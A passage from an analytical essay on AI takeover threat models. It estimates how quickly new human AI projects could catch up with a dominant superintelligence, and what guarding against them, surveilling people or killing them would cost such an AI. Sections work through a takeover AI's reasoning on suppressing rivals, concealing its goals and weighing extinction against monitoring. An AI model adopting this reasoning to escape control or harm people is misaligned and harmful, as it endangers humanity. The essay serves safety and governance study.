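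These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the feedback of AI quality on itself. That range is mostly positive, so about five-eighths of the runs should contain an intelligence explosion by assumption. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion, 80 were driven by reinvestment in hardware, and 2 were driven by the loop between use and quality. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

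Once a lead starts growing in the model, it can also easily become extreme. Gaps are measured as logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio, and a fivefold lead in income becomes 25-fold after one doubling and 625-fold after the next. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, a lead that grows without limit in the current model might instead settle at a very large but finite size.

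Even a self-reinforcing lead can stay small for a long time. In runs where the lead was self-reinforcing but did not reach a hundredfold, the leader's income averaged 1.3 times the follower's after twenty years. The follower can also counter the leader more easily when there is no intelligence explosion. Sytsma tested strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, beginning once the leader was five times richer. Among runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, the restrictions prevented it in 93% of those without an intelligence explosion and 12% of those with one.

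Sytsma cites Davidson's 2025 argument that a difference in growth rates could produce dominance through economic size alone. A country with a quarter of world output could outgrow the rest if it had a lasting advantage in its growth rate, but its initial size would not be enough if the others traded with each other. If it grew by 30% a year while the others grew by 10%, it would take about six and a half years to match their combined output, but about 34 years to produce a hundred times as much as the others combined.

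Neither analysis is about an AI that has taken over. Sytsma assumes that AI can do all human work and that its owners stay in control, and leaves out alliances. A dominant AI might not need to outgrow the human economy if it could seize part of it or stop its growth. But if it left that economy running and only tried to stay ahead, the same calculation would apply to it as to a leading country.

### How followers keep up

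A leader's advantage may also shrink because followers work to reduce it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the argument that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, so extending the frontier costs more than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation, and so benefit from the leader's work without stealing anything from the leader's computers.

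A rival could also steal the leader's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes could bring a company to level four or five. A country that feared permanent defeat might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

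A lead in AI might not turn quickly into military power. On one view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly, even a much smarter leader might not be able to build enough of these weapons in time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard none of these points as conclusive. Better algorithms might keep producing large gains even if more chips and data did not, and AI might help companies protect their models. Their argument is also about countries, and they point out that an intelligence explosion increases the risk that people lose control of the leading AI, in which case no country would hold the decisive advantage. But the escaped AI could hold that advantage itself, so for the question of new rivals, this objection supports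 the possibility of a decisive advantage.

### Long windows and windows that never close

A dominant AI would probably face better-prepared newcomers after a slow takeoff than after a fast one. If Christiano is right, people would already have built many systems nearly as good as the leader, and a great many people would know how to build more. The leader would start only slightly ahead of what people could build next.

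By the earlier formula, a leader whose power grows by 30% a year needs about 24 years to increase its advantage 500-fold if what people can build does not improve, and about 78 years if it improves by 20% a year.

Shared research could keep the window open even while the leader's stock of secrets grows. Suppose that power is proportional to the number of ideas an actor has, that a constant share *s* of the leader's new ideas is private, and that people get all the rest. In the long run, the leader's power divided by that of the best AI people could build approaches

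1/(1 − *s*)

If each idea adds a fixed amount of power, a leader that keeps 10% of its ideas private ends up only 1.1 times as powerful as its rivals. Keeping 30% private makes it 1.4 times as powerful, and a thousandfold advantage requires keeping 99.9% private. But if each idea multiplies power by a fixed percentage, the ratio grows without limit for any constant private share, and the window eventually closes. With Kokotajlo's fallback of 30%, the window could therefore close or stay open forever, depending on how ideas combine.

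A takeover could suddenly increase the share of its discoveries that an AI keeps to itself. If the AI stopped selling or publishing anything, it would keep nearly all of them, and people would have to rely on their own research. But if it still depended on human laboratories for new ideas, potential rivals could learn from the same laboratories. The AI would then have to accept that human science would also help those rivals, or control who could use the results.

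Sytsma's simulations suggest that the wait could vary widely even when a lead is growing. Among runs with an intelligence explosion, those that reached a hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average to do so, while the slowest-growing leads were barely noticeable after twenty. When a lead fades, waiting weakens the leader's position. To stay dominant, the leader would have to act against new projects while it was still ahead, then keep rivals from catching up for as long as new projects could start.

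Some of the doubts raised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would apply better than others after a takeover. Diminishing returns come from the technology itself, so they could slow a dominant AI as much as a company. Distillation and theft would help a newcomer only if people could still access the leader's answers or its trained model. With that access, a new project might start close to the leader's current level, even if that level was many years ahead of anything people had built themselves.

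## How quickly a new human project could catch up

What people still have after a takeover determines how far behind the leader a new project starts. With a recent model and a working data centre, they might need only months to get back to where humanity was before the takeover. If they had to rebuild the chip industry first, they might need decades.

### What a project needs

Building a powerful AI takes specialised chips, electricity, data, methods and people who know how to use them. A project can skip much of this work if it has the weights of an existing model, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour.

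Weights, data and published methods would probably survive a takeover best, because copies are easy to make and already widespread. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded more than 700 million times, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The most advanced weights and methods are more likely to disappear, because only a few companies have them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described in detail how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023.

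*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI proposal for a worldwide halt, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. But a new project might not need many of them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

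How quickly a new project could catch up depends more on chips than on electricity. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its AI companies remain behind because they lack advanced chips and memory.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Many of those chips might survive a takeover, but they would eventually wear out, and very few companies can make more. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Chip manufacturing is therefore probably the easiest of these inputs to lose in a war or an economic collapse.

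### Three starting points

A group that still has recent weights and a data centre can run its model immediately. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a rough figure of three months for a new training run. The group also has to work out what to train. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Together, these figures suggest that the group would need several months to a year to catch up.

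People who had the knowledge but had to gather hardware would probably need years. Scher and colleagues guess that if both the United States and China stopped, the next closest country or company would catch up in a couple of years. But that competitor could buy chips in a working economy, while people after a takeover might have to collect them from whatever remained.

A new human project could need a lot of chips to catch up. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, training it in 90 days would take about 65,000 H100s. That is only 0.3% of the world's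 AI chips, if the average one is as fast as an H100, but the project would have to gather, connect and power them.

A society that had to rebuild its chip industry would need much longer. Scher and colleagues think that a country without that industry or any existing chips "might take a decade or more" to build what it needed for AI. They are describing a country whose other industries and universities still work. After a takeover that left neither, several decades would be just as plausible, and people might never succeed.

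These times are largely guesswork. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how long it takes to make AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given capability among the field's open research questions. The estimates also cover only the time to match one of today's leading models. Building an AI that could threaten the dominant one would take longer, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer.

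The table shows how long after the takeover a project could still start and finish before the leader is out of reach. It combines rough rebuilding times for the three cases with earlier examples of how long a leader might need to get that far ahead. Because the rebuilding times are minimums, these are the latest possible start dates.

| What people still have | Time to rebuild | Leader safe after 9 months | Leader safe after 9 years | Leader safe after 78 years |
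|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent weights and a data centre | 6 months | 3 months | 8.5 years | 77.5 years |
| Knowledge, but no assembled hardware | 2 years | Too late | 7 years | 76 years |
| No AI chips or chip industry | 10 years | Too late | Too late | 68 years |

Only people who kept a data centre have time to build a challenger if the leading AI improves very quickly, but even a society that lost its chip industry has decades to start if the AI improves slowly.

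### How far behind followers are today

We can check the shortest of these times against the gaps between today's developers. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the one between China and the United States.

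Estimates of how far a model lags depend heavily on the choice of test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek itself reported, the model seemed only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models?* similarly finds lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer figures are probably closer to the truth.

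Hacking ability may matter more than general ability in a conflict between AIs. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October.

A lag of a few months can still be a large gap in what models can do. In July, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, the American models gained full control of the target program in about half of 41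 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The gap also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap between American and Chinese models at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But that figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and doesn't measure how many months DeepSeek would need to catch up. A month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a broader index and the best American model scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

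Models that run on home computers are also not very far behind. In an August 2025 analysis archived by the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The gap may have grown since then. Tom's Hardware reports that Qwen 3.8-27B, a recent model that people can often run at home, scores 20 on the same index where the leader scores 65.

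Running a model is much easier than training one. A home computer with last year's weights could help a new project with programming and research, but it could not train a new frontier model by itself.

### What followers learn from the leader

People would probably fall further behind a hostile leader than today's followers are behind the leading companies, because those followers learn a lot from the leaders' research, staff and model outputs. A joint report by US House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese companies deny this.

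Epoch AI cautiously estimates that training on a better model's outputs can reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold. Suppose the saving is fivefold, and other progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability threefold every year. A follower that lost access to the leader's outputs and could not get more chips would then need about a year and a half of that progress to make up the loss.

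Recent restrictions are a small example of this. American companies have made it harder to copy their models' reasoning, and the US government has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese lag, recently estimated at three to six months, could grow to about nine. It is hard to tell how much each restriction contributes. A dominant AI could withhold much more by publishing nothing and answering no questions.

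A dominant AI could not hide everything that would help a new project catch up. Epoch AI notes that once one company makes a breakthrough, others put more effort into reproducing it because they know it is possible. A successful takeover would prove that people can build a superintelligence. The AI would also have to find the copies of anything people had already downloaded before it could take them back.

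The gaps are also misleading because they measure the distance between established developers. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison of hacking ability, is a typical case. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in 2019 and released their first large language model in 2021, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2. A lag of six or seven months behind the frontier therefore follows years of building a team, software and data. A new project might have to repeat much of that work.

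Today's followers, however, have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. A follower with as many chips as the leader might catch up faster than these companies do. An existing rival with its own large data centres could be in that position, but new human projects would probably have fewer chips than Z.ai has now.

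### The smallest project that matters

The computing needed for a given capability keeps falling, so ever smaller projects become dangerous for as long as rivals can still catch up. Pilz and colleagues report, for example, that training an AI to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper computing.

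Estimates vary widely on how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. Scher and colleagues assume it falls threefold each year, while Epoch AI estimates about sixfold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much faster rate for developers who are catching up.

A single comparison in Epoch AI's data can produce such a high number. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher than Grok 4, from July 2025, but took about 86 times less computing to train. However, the computing figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks its developer probably trained it inefficiently. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of training on outputs from Claude models, so Kimi K2.5 may have needed less computing partly because it drew on computing Anthropic had already done.

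*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that training efficiency improves exponentially. It argues that many optimisations have a ceiling, and that other gains come from better data, including the outputs of stronger models. If so, people cut off from the leader's outputs would see smaller gains than followers do today.

Running AI has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of this decline comes from better hardware and market forces, which might not continue after a takeover.

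The next table shows what the two middle estimates imply for the earlier example, a project with 65,000 H100s. It also shows the world's 20.2 million AI chips, each treated as one H100, divided by the project's size.

| Years later | Chips needed if the requirement falls threefold a year | Projects the world's chips could supply | Chips needed if it falls sixfold a year | Projects the world's chips could supply |
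|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,000 | 310 | 65,000 | 310 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 2,800 | 1,800 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 800 | 25,000 | 50 | 400,000 |
| 6 | 90 | 230,000 | 1 or 2 | 15 million |

These project counts are upper limits, since a dominant AI would probably control many of the chips and few of the remaining owners would try to build a rival. Nobody knows whether a model trained on that scale could become dangerous to a superintelligence. But if a project of a given size would be dangerous at the start, far more groups could run an equivalent one after a few years. At the faster rate, an equivalent project would need about 50 chips after four years.

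The computing requirement falls only if somebody finds better methods. If all human AI research stopped after a takeover, the requirement would stay the same however much time passed. Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which equals almost two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate.

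### Why efficiency helps the leader too

Better methods also make the leader stronger, if it has access to them. Pilz and colleagues write an AI's performance *p* as a function of *i*, the amount its developer spends on computing:

*p* = *f*(*i*)

As chips and algorithms improve, the same spending buys better performance. This performance effect lets the biggest spender move on to a new frontier. Any fixed level of performance also costs less, and this access effect lets more people reach an old frontier.

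Suppose the leader has 10 million chips and a new project has 1,000, and efficiency triples every year for both. The leader keeps its 10,000-to-1 advantage in computing, but after about two years the project can do what took 10,000 chips at the start.

If a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm, this creates more possible threats to the leader every year, however far ahead the leader is. A newcomer that has to come within some ratio of the leader's power does not become more dangerous through improvements that the leader also gets. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to use their better models for defence, for instance by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. They also warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that a better model does not help the defender enough. A dominant AI might not be vulnerable to biological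 weapons, but it could have other weaknesses that favour attackers as strongly.

Near a performance ceiling, followers would catch up as in the earlier logistic example. However, Pilz and colleagues note that the leader could still run more copies of its AI, or run them faster.

### How small a project overseers would have to notice

Proposals for an enforced international halt show what human governments might have to do to prevent new projects. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. They would also ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities.

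Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the sixteen-H100 limit equals between 48 and 160 home computers. A training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit would cost about a million dollars.

MIRI chose limits well below today's frontier because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence requires. It concedes that overseers probably could not reliably monitor groups as small as 16 chips. It is somewhat reassured that such a group would need two years to reach the training limit, since a run that long might attract attention.

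Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests limiting training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit. Its limit on running AI is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s by MIRI's figures. Overseers would find projects of that size much more easily, but they would have to accept a greater risk that a smaller project was dangerous.

Any fixed limit protects less as methods improve. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) therefore includes an article that would lower its thresholds over time. If the 16-chip limit had to fall threefold every year, it would reach the level of a single home computer in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor all consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. This is one reason they want to restrict AI research as well as chips, so that the limit does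 not have to keep falling.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the computing requirement falls, a halt would first fail at finding existing chips that people have hidden. The search becomes intractable because smaller facilities are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings to check. They expect overseers to still be able to control known facilities and to track new chips, since so few factories make them. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

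Human overseers would also have to respect ordinary uses of computers. MIRI, for example, set its monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. A hostile AI might not care about such uses and could set stricter limits from the start. But if it let people keep improving their methods, even those limits would eventually be too loose.

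## When new projects stop being a threat, and the cost of guarding until then

Limits on chips and training runs can delay a new human project, but a dominant AI would have to keep enforcing them until new projects were no longer a threat.

### What overwhelming superiority includes

To be safe from new human projects, a dominant AI has to notice them, stop them in time, and survive any AI it fails to prevent. It also needs resources that an equally intelligent newcomer could not match.

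Let *m* be the chance that the leader misses a project, *s* the chance that it fails to stop a project it has noticed, and *v* the chance that a finished newcomer does it serious harm. The risk from each project is

(*m* + (1 − *m*)*s*) × *v*

If the leader misses one project in ten and fails to stop one in ten of the rest, 19% of projects produce an AI. If one in a thousand of those AIs would seriously harm the leader, each project carries a risk of about 0.02%.

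Better guarding lowers *m* and *s*, but the leader has to keep it up, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to notice each project. The leader can stop guarding only when *v* becomes tiny. If *v* is one in a billion, the leader could let a thousand projects finish and face a total risk of one in a million.

A large lead in intelligence is one way to make *v* small, but the lead may not last. Once a newcomer reaches the same capability ceiling as the leader, *v* depends on resources. A newcomer with one data centre would face a leader with most of the world's chips, factories and energy. To grow, it would need resources from places the leader controlled.

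A leader's resources protect it only if no single event can destroy them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) describe an AI-run institution that keeps copies of everything important in many places. A local disaster could not destroy it, but a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack still might. They are most uncertain about hacking, because in a world with centralised power one flaw could cause damage everywhere. A newcomer that is good at hacking could therefore be dangerous even with very few resources.

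### Why intelligence alone may not be enough

Nuclear weapons can let a weak country hold off a much stronger one. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that even a large lead in AI might not let one country dominate another that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

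An attacker would have to disable nearly the whole arsenal at once, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If a country has 300 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5%. To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each weapon could be no higher than about 1 in 30,000.

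The attacker also cannot rehearse on the real target, since a rehearsal would look like the start of a war. It can practise on a model of it, but Winter-Levy notes that the model is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the other side's secret systems. A more intelligent AI could build a better model and infer more from the facts it had, but it might not know which facts were missing. An AI that planned to remove every possible source of rivals in one move would have the same problem, and a failed attempt would warn the survivors.

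Wealth does not guarantee control either. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they can do little to force it to do things it strongly opposes. In the earlier examples, newcomers became harmless once the advantage reached a thousandfold. That advantage would be far too small if newcomers could get a weapon whose effect did not depend on the size of their economy.

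The comparison with nuclear deterrence has limits. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect politics, bureaucracy and moral norms to hold governments back even after a sudden technical breakthrough, and an AI might have none of these constraints. An AI with copies in many places might also accept damage that no government would. But people with nuclear weapons could protect a new project by threatening the data centres and power stations on which the leader depended. The leader would then be safe only once it could survive losing them.

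Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident that deterrence would hold. Pimpale argues that high cost, rather than any law of physics, has prevented a disarming first strike. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold for the country that leads in AI. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up with the attacker. If the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, the defender can outbuild the attacker.

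Even if Pimpale is right, the leader has to build a great deal of equipment first, and rivals can see much of that construction. Winter-Levy thinks other countries would have longer to respond to large military construction projects than to a sudden improvement, which might be invisible from outside, in how a country analyses the intelligence it already collects.

AI could also make hiding easier. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist argues that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". If so, people who still had good AI tools after a takeover could use them to hide a new project, although the leader would presumably have better tools for finding it.

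### The cost of watching everyone

Soares and Christiano disagreed in 2023 about how hard it would be for an AI to guard against people. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares imagines a monitoring system that detects and shuts down every attempt to build a competing superintelligence, even as people try to subvert it. He asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists" at its rear when getting rid of people sounds much easier to him than building such a system.

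Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion. Christiano puts a trillionth of humanity's present resources at $100 a year. If guarding takes so few resources, a very powerful AI would save almost nothing by killing people for its own safety, and even a tiny preference for keeping them alive could be enough for it to spare them. Christiano made an exception for weak AI, which might find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict.

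Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, supported Christiano in the same discussion. He argued that an AI society could maintain several superintelligent police for each human, because they would be more copies of the AI and robots it already used everywhere else. The energy needed to run them would not be large compared with what human bodies use.

A human body runs on about 100 watts and a brain on about 20, so five AIs as efficient as brains would use as much power as the person they watched. Watching eight billion people this way would take 0.8 terawatts, which is about 4% of the power humanity uses today but only about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output. That would be a noticeable share of the power available to an AI that had just taken over, but a negligible share for one that had spread through the solar system.

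Today's computers are much less efficient than brains, so the cost would be higher at first. Finnveden and colleagues report that renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and estimate that together they probably at least match a human brain's computing power. Renting that much computing around the clock for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times world output.

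The table shows how this burden shrinks for an AI that starts with resources equal to world output. A doubling means its resources double relative to the cost of watching everyone, either because it has grown or because computing has become cheaper.

| Doublings | Share of the AI's resources needed | With one doubling a year | With one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700% | At the takeover | At the takeover |
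| 3 | 88% | 3 years | 3 months |
| 10 | 0.7% | 10 years | 10 months |
| 20 | 0.0007% | 20 years | 20 months |
| 43 | Under a trillionth | 43 years | About 3.6 years |

Soares's argument is therefore strongest just after a takeover, when the leader lacks the resources to watch everyone closely, while the reply from Christiano and Shulman is strongest much later. They may disagree less about the resources that guarding would eventually require than about what an AI would do before reaching that point, which could take a few months or several decades.

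Soares told Christiano that he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and that he suspects the two of them disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. But if a decisive advantage comes quickly and keeps growing, guarding against rivals soon takes few resources, which weakens the argument that an AI would have to kill people to prevent a second superintelligence. Soares's other argument, that an indifferent AI would use up the energy and matter people need, does not depend on how hard it is to guard against rivals.

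The table covers only computing, but the AI would also need sensors and some way to intervene. There might not be enough chips, either. Even if each of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world could run one watcher, there would be only one watcher for every 400 people, and the leader would have no chips left for anything else.

However, a leader would hardly need to watch everyone as closely as chip engineers. At the 2022 price, watching 10,000 frontier AI researchers would cost less than $1 billion a year. This would only delay the threat, because other people could learn the same skills.

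Christiano's one-in-a-billion figure is also harder to support than the claim that guarding would take few resources. An AI can calculate how many watchers it has the resources to run, but it may have no good way to measure how often they would all miss a hidden project.

### What the length of the window means for people

If new projects can threaten a dominant AI for only a short time, it may only have to stop people from running large AI projects for a few months. After that, it would no longer have this reason to restrict or harm anyone. If new projects never stop being a threat, the AI would have to watch people permanently or remove them. The temptation to kill people is greatest when the threat lasts a long time and guarding against it is unreliable.

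Suppose the leading AI has a 1% chance each month of losing control to a newcomer while new projects are still a threat. The total risk is about 9% over nine months and about 66% over nine years. If the AI cared only about its own survival, and expected that trying to wipe out humanity would carry a 20% chance of its own destruction, it would prefer to guard for nine months but would rather attack than guard for nine years.

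Fear of new projects is only one reason people might die in an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about 50% of people would die on average. That average includes a 25% chance of human extinction, and in the remaining cases about 35% of people die on average. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

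Greenblatt expects the most deaths from rapid industrial growth, which could make Earth uninhabitable. It would kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of extinction. If this growth did not cause extinction, the effort to take and keep power would kill about another 25%, with a 5% chance of extinction. A wish to kill people for its own sake adds a 4% chance.

The length of the window matters most for killings meant to keep power. Greenblatt points out that an AI might take over without gaining total dominance, leaving people at least a slight threat to it. Killing most of them could then improve its chances of staying in power. Caring slightly about people would probably not stop the AI, because it would have too much to lose. However, killing fewer people might help it keep human allies for a while.

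If an AI cared even slightly about people, that could be enough to save them from industrial growth. According to Greenblatt, keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that an AI would care this much and that it would be enough. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. If the commenter is right, a quick end to the danger from new projects would not save most people, and the rapid growth that ended it might kill them.

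One objection to these estimates is that a partial catastrophe may not stay partial. People who saw an AI making Earth uninhabitable would fight back, even if they had accepted its rule until then. They would either stop it or give it a strong reason to kill them all. Armies, hospitals and power grids can also keep deaths low for a long time, but they tend to fail suddenly. Once they collapse, an enemy that can kill half of humanity can probably kill nearly everyone. On this view, either few people or nearly everyone would die in most outcomes.

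The objection also casts doubt on the idea that an AI could disable people briefly and then leave them alone. If the disabling killed many people, the survivors would have more reason to build a challenger. But a challenger would help them only while new projects could still threaten the leading AI, so a leading AI that could wait a few months might need to do very little harm to keep itself safe.

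### An AI that still needs workers

Killing everyone would be self-defeating for an AI that still depended on human labour. The research group AI Impacts argues that if every person died today, the power grid would fail and nobody would replace chips as they wore out, which takes about five to seven years. An AI could avoid this by first practising every skill it would need, from running power stations to making chips. But people would notice an AI teaching itself to make chips much more easily than one lying about its goals.

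A commenter objected that the argument overstates the AI's difficulties because little effort went into looking for solutions from the AI's point of view. The argument is also mainly about an AI that kills everyone at the moment of takeover. After takeover, an AI could practise in the open, so it might keep people alive for some years and still kill them later.

In a January 2026 post, Cotra suggests that dependence would end once a population of AIs was "self-sufficient", meaning it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died, using robots and factories that already existed. Cotra thinks AIs might reach this point within five years and more likely than not will within ten. An AI would have to be self-sufficient before it could kill everyone and survive, but Cotra thinks it could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks.

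The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, he gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years. His main reason is that robots would have to be cheap, durable and easy to repair as well as skilful. He also thinks that much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in the heads of people who run particular machines. If those people disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

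Cotra replied that companies have strong reasons to train AI on exactly this knowledge, and that future AI might work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that can copy themselves.

They also disagree about how many workers an AI would need just before it became self-sufficient. Cotra suggested that a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces might be enough, with the AI telling them what to do. Lee thought tens of millions was more likely, because even if robots did 99% of the work, people would have to be present in every mine, forest and crawl space to do the last 1%. It would be easy to watch a thousand people but not tens of millions spread across the world.

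This dependence makes it harder for a dominant AI to end the threat from new projects by taking away people's ability to build another AI. The engineers who keep chip factories running for the leader also know how to make chips for a rival. A leader that needed them would have to guard them until machines could replace them or until it was too powerful for newcomers to threaten. If the two median forecasts are a rough guide, replacing the engineers with machines could take about ten years on Cotra's view and about fifty on Lee's. Those forecasts assume that companies do the automating, but a superintelligence that controlled the world's industry might do it faster.

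### Bargaining while power is shifting

Workers whom an AI cannot replace have something to bargain with. In Goldstein's bargaining model, war destroys a share *d* of all resources and the winner takes the rest. A side that wins with probability *p* therefore has an expected share of *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting.

Suppose people have a 30% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of everything. People can then expect 24% of everything from war, and the AI 56%. Any deal that gives people between 24% and 44% is better for both sides than fighting. Such a deal always exists if the two sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep their promises.

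When an AI is growing stronger, its promises are hard to trust. Suppose the same resources are at stake in each of ten periods, a war permanently destroys 20% of them and the winner keeps the rest, and people's chance of winning falls from 30% to 1% after the first period. If people fight at once, they can expect 24% of the resources in each period, or 2.4 periods' worth in total. If they make a deal, the AI could give them everything in the first period and then use its new strength to demand better terms. Fighting over the last nine periods would be worth only 0.07 of a period's resources to them, so they can count on only about 1.07 periods' worth in total. No offer the AI can make in the first period would therefore persuade them to wait.

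Political scientists call a war that starts for this reason preventive. One of Goldstein's examples is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent a shift in power. The stronger side might also expect such an attack and strike first. Goldstein argues that fast shifts are especially dangerous because leaders tend to see the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how strong it will become, and because they have less time to find allies or negotiate. Gradual shifts leave more room for a series of small deals.

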